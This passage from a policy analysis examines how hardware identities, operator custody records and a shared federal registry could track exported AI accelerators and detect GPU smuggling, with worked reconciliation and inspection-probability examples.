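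Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software at neoclouds outside the US (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA intends to verify hardware identities and locations during BIS inspections and to make its own physical checks after delivery. NVIDIA has not explained what happens to a customer that refuses.

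The service estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light travels that distance and back in roughly 0.2 milliseconds, so small software delays can distort the measurement. At that accuracy, the method could show that a GPU was in greater Singapore, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it was in.

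### How far operator identities reach

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then. Fleet Intelligence covers fewer chips than Commerce approved for Tencent, and fewer than AWS has in its Project Rainier cluster of Trainium2 chips.

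These figures do not give the share of the world's accelerators that Google, Microsoft and AWS hold. Even a good estimate of that share would only set an upper limit on what operator identities can contribute. Let h be the share that the operators hold, t the fraction of those accelerators in machines with the operator's own root of trust, and r the fraction whose individual identities appear in the operator's signed records. The useful reach is

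h × t × r.

If h = 0.6, t = 0.9 and r = 0.5, which are invented values, operator identities would help track 27% of all accelerators. Google's attestation policies could make r high, but public documents do not show how many accelerators they list. The published designs for Cerberus and Nitro give even less basis for an estimate. Estimates of computing power also need care, because an old accelerator and a new one each take one registry entry but differ greatly in speed.

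The published figures on smuggling are mostly about chips outside the three operators' fleets. In the most prominent, a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer reported that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months, or about 33,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Grunewald describes single shipments of anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Both are evidence of a large trade, but neither measures what fraction of all exported chips is smuggled.

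Reports can also confuse chips with servers. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes an alleged plot to send 600 restricted NVIDIA chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 each, which is closer to the price of an eight-GPU server than of a single GPU. If the 600 were eight-GPU servers, they would contain 4,800 GPUs.

### Gaps in custody

A cloud operator establishes its identity for an accelerator when it receives and enrols the chip, but much of the known smuggling happens earlier or elsewhere. Grunewald describes a common pattern in which a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. No cloud operator ever holds these chips, so Titan, Cerberus and Nitro cannot detect the diversion.

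Visual inspection may not help either. In another case described by the Washington Examiner, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who sent each accelerator a nonce would have discovered that accelerators were missing, but one who challenged only the boards might not have if the dummies had working security chips.

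Accelerators stored in a warehouse are hard to check this way because they have no power. A registry could give each new accelerator a deadline for its first signed response, say 90 days after shipment, and investigate those that miss it. Many would miss it for legitimate reasons, so the registry would also need a way for holders to report unopened stock.

An accelerator's certificates do not record its resale, but Huizenga's draft includes disposal in what an operator certifies, which should produce a dated statement that the chip has left the operator's possession. The next holder may be a broker that has no root of trust and signs nothing. Unless the registry required the buyer to accept the transfer, it would contain the chip's history but not its current location.

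Smaller clouds that buy standard servers usually have only the identities that came with the hardware. NVIDIA's new requirement is aimed at this group, at least outside the US. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, shows why the group matters. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China, and that Commerce added it to the Entity List, which restricts its access to US technology, on 23 November 2026. A company in that position could not usefully vouch for its own stock, and under the June draft its statements would count only if Commerce first judged it reliable.

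An operator's hardware on a customer's premises falls between these cases. AWS owns and manages its Outposts racks, but the customer controls the building, and AWS's instance attestation does not support Outposts. AWS might find it hard to certify continuous and secure control of an accelerator there. For such hardware, a direct challenge to the accelerator and an occasional inspection would be better evidence than the operator's inventory.

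### When the operator designed the accelerator

The independence of a registry's records depends on how many companies would have to falsify them to hide an accelerator. Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium chips and Microsoft's Maia chips are useful test cases.

| Evidence | NVIDIA GPU in an operator's data centre | Accelerator that the operator designed |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | NVIDIA | The operator, or a supplier working for it |
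| Number of chips sold or delivered | NVIDIA | The operator |
| Statement of who holds the chip | The operator | The operator |
| Number of chips manufactured | NVIDIA's factory | The operator's factory |

If an operator tried to hide 100 NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA's sales records would show the purchase, and whoever runs the registry could ask where the GPUs were. But the operator could leave 100 accelerators of its own design out of both the list of certified chips and the list of installed ones. The two lists would still match, and the only outside evidence of the missing chips would be at the factory that made them.

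Under Huizenga's draft, a company that only fabricates chips would not have to provide a security mechanism. But Commerce could probably ask the factory for a count, because its power to demand information extends to people involved in manufacture. If a factory delivered 11,000 chips and the operator reported 10,000 accelerators, the missing 1,000 might have failed their tests, or the operator might have used them without declaring them. A registry would need test records or proof of destruction to tell the difference.

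This weakness may matter less for smuggling, because an operator that keeps its accelerators in its own buildings has no resellers who could divert them. It is a much bigger problem if a government wants to know how many accelerators the operator has.

### A worked registry of 10,000 accelerators

In an invented example of how the records would work together, a chipmaker ships 10,000 accelerators, 8,000 to an operator and 2,000 to resellers. The operator installs its 8,000 on 1,000 boards, eight to a board. Sixteen of these chips later fail, and the operator replaces them with chips of the same model from one of the resellers.

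| What a registry would know | Vendor identities and sales list | Board identities alone | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in existence | 10,000 | Unknown | 10,000 |
| Boards in service | Unknown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accelerators on a given board | Unknown | Unknown | The eight identities now on it |
| The sixteen removed accelerators | Still listed as the operator's | No trace | Removed, with the date and former board |
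| The sixteen replacements | Still listed as a reseller's | No trace | Installed, with the date and board |
| The other 1,984 at resellers | First buyer only | No trace | First buyer only |

The sales list has the right total but the wrong holder or status for 32 accelerators. If the operator allowed it, the registry could correct the list by challenging every accelerator in the operator's data centres. It would get 8,000 valid answers, 7,984 matching the operator's original purchases and 16 matching the reseller's stock. These answers would reveal the swap but not where in the fleet it happened.

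Board identities would not reveal the swap or a theft. An official who multiplied 1,000 boards by eight would get the right total only if every slot was full.

With the joined record, the registry can do a simple reconciliation:

10,000 shipped = 8,000 installed + 16 removed + 1,984 at resellers.

It can then ask what happened to the sixteen. If the operator proves that it destroyed ten and returned four to the chipmaker, two remain unexplained. The record narrows an investigation from 8,000 accelerators to two, but it helps little with the 1,984, almost a fifth of the total. For those, the registry lists only the first buyer until the next holder reports or the accelerators answer a challenge.

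This all assumes that the operator updates the record honestly. Suppose it instead sells the sixteen originals and continues to list them as installed. An inspector who visits n of the 1,000 boards at random, and compares the accelerators' keys with the list, finds at least one false entry with probability

P = 1 − C(1000 − m, n) / C(1000, n),

where m is the number of boards with a false entry and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

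| Where the sixteen were | 50 boards inspected | 100 boards inspected |
|---|---|---|
| On sixteen different boards | 56% | 82% |
| On two boards, eight from each | 10% | 19% |

Random visits are much better at detecting scattered thefts than the loss of whole servers. To detect missing servers, the registry could remotely challenge all 8,000 listed accelerators and use the visits to check that the responses come from the right building.

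### Three ways to organise a shared registry

Huizenga's draft allows a federal record but leaves its structure to Commerce. The comparison below covers three possible structures and does not describe existing proposals.

A shared registry could attach operators' statements to a vendor identifier. The registry creates one entry for each accelerator, identified by the chipmaker's name and a hardware identity that survives firmware updates. The operator then adds signed statements about custody, such as "on board 412 in Malaysia since 3 March". When the accelerator is sold, the seller's statement ends and the buyer's begins. If two operators claim the same accelerator, both claims appear under one entry, so the conflict is visible at once and the registry does not count the accelerator twice.

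Each registry entry needs separate fields for identity and custody, because one can be in doubt while the other is still reliable. Suppose the chipmaker revokes the certificates of 200 accelerators after a leak, and the operator holds 150 of them. If the registry deleted the entries, it would stop counting 150 accelerators that still exist. It should instead mark their identities as doubtful, keep the operator's custody statements, and arrange an inspection.

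Confidentiality is the main cost to operators, since the registry would hold a map of their fleets. An operator could limit this by giving the country openly and hiding the building's name in a hash,

q = H(z || building),

where z is a long random number. It would reveal z and the building's name only when an inspector asked. The inspector could recompute q and confirm that the operator had not changed its answer since filing. Without z, an outsider could simply hash the name of every known data centre until one matched.

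With separate registries, each operator keeps its own list and answers questions from officials. This protects commercial information best and needs the least new infrastructure, but it makes double counting likely. If the operator in the example sells its sixteen removed accelerators to a second operator and forgets to close their entries, the first operator reports 8,016 accelerators and the second reports sixteen, for a total of 8,032 when only 8,016 exist. If each operator uses its own identifiers, officials cannot tell which sixteen entries are duplicates.

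A revocation by one operator would not apply to the other lists either. One operator might reject A3 after a leak at the chipmaker while another continued to accept it, and neither would have to explain the difference. Officials could help by requiring every operator to include the vendor identifier, but this would involve most of the disclosure of a central registry without providing its automatic matching. Accelerators held by resellers and brokers would still not appear on any list.

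Under mutual recognition, chipmakers and operators would keep their own certificate authorities but agree to accept each other's certificates. If they negotiate in pairs, n authorities need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so six need 15 and ten need 45. A common set of rules would reduce this to one agreement for each authority.

Recognition makes it easier to check a signature, but it does not show that two certificates refer to the same accelerator. The registry would still need a shared identifier, or a device key that appears in both certificate chains. The authorities would also need a rule for revocation. If one operator's revocation automatically bound all the others, a mistake or a malicious employee could disqualify a working accelerator across the industry. If each operator decided for itself, a stolen identity could keep working wherever staff were slow to act. Recognition also creates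 the risk that a careless authority could enrol a counterfeit and all the others would accept it.

| | Vendor identifier with statements | Separate operator registries | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Visible as rival claims under one entry | Likely without a shared identifier | Possible unless certificates share a key or identifier |
| Conflicting revocations | Separate fields for identity and custody | Each operator decides for itself | Depends on the agreed rule |
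| Confidentiality | The registry sees fleet data, with some details hidden | Operators keep most data | Inventories stay private, but certificates may expose some details |
| Who settles disputes | The government that runs the registry | Nobody, unless officials intervene | An arbiter that the members appoint |

The vendor identifier with statements fits best for the exports that the act covers, because Commerce would already have the power to verify ownership and location and could order an inspection when two claims conflicted. Mutual recognition would suit a registry shared by several governments, because a foreign government may not accept Commerce as the judge of a dispute about chips on its own territory.

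Any of these arrangements would need people to investigate the conflicts. The Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the act to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. In a registry of one million accelerators, a conflict in one entry per thousand would add 1,000 cases to their work.
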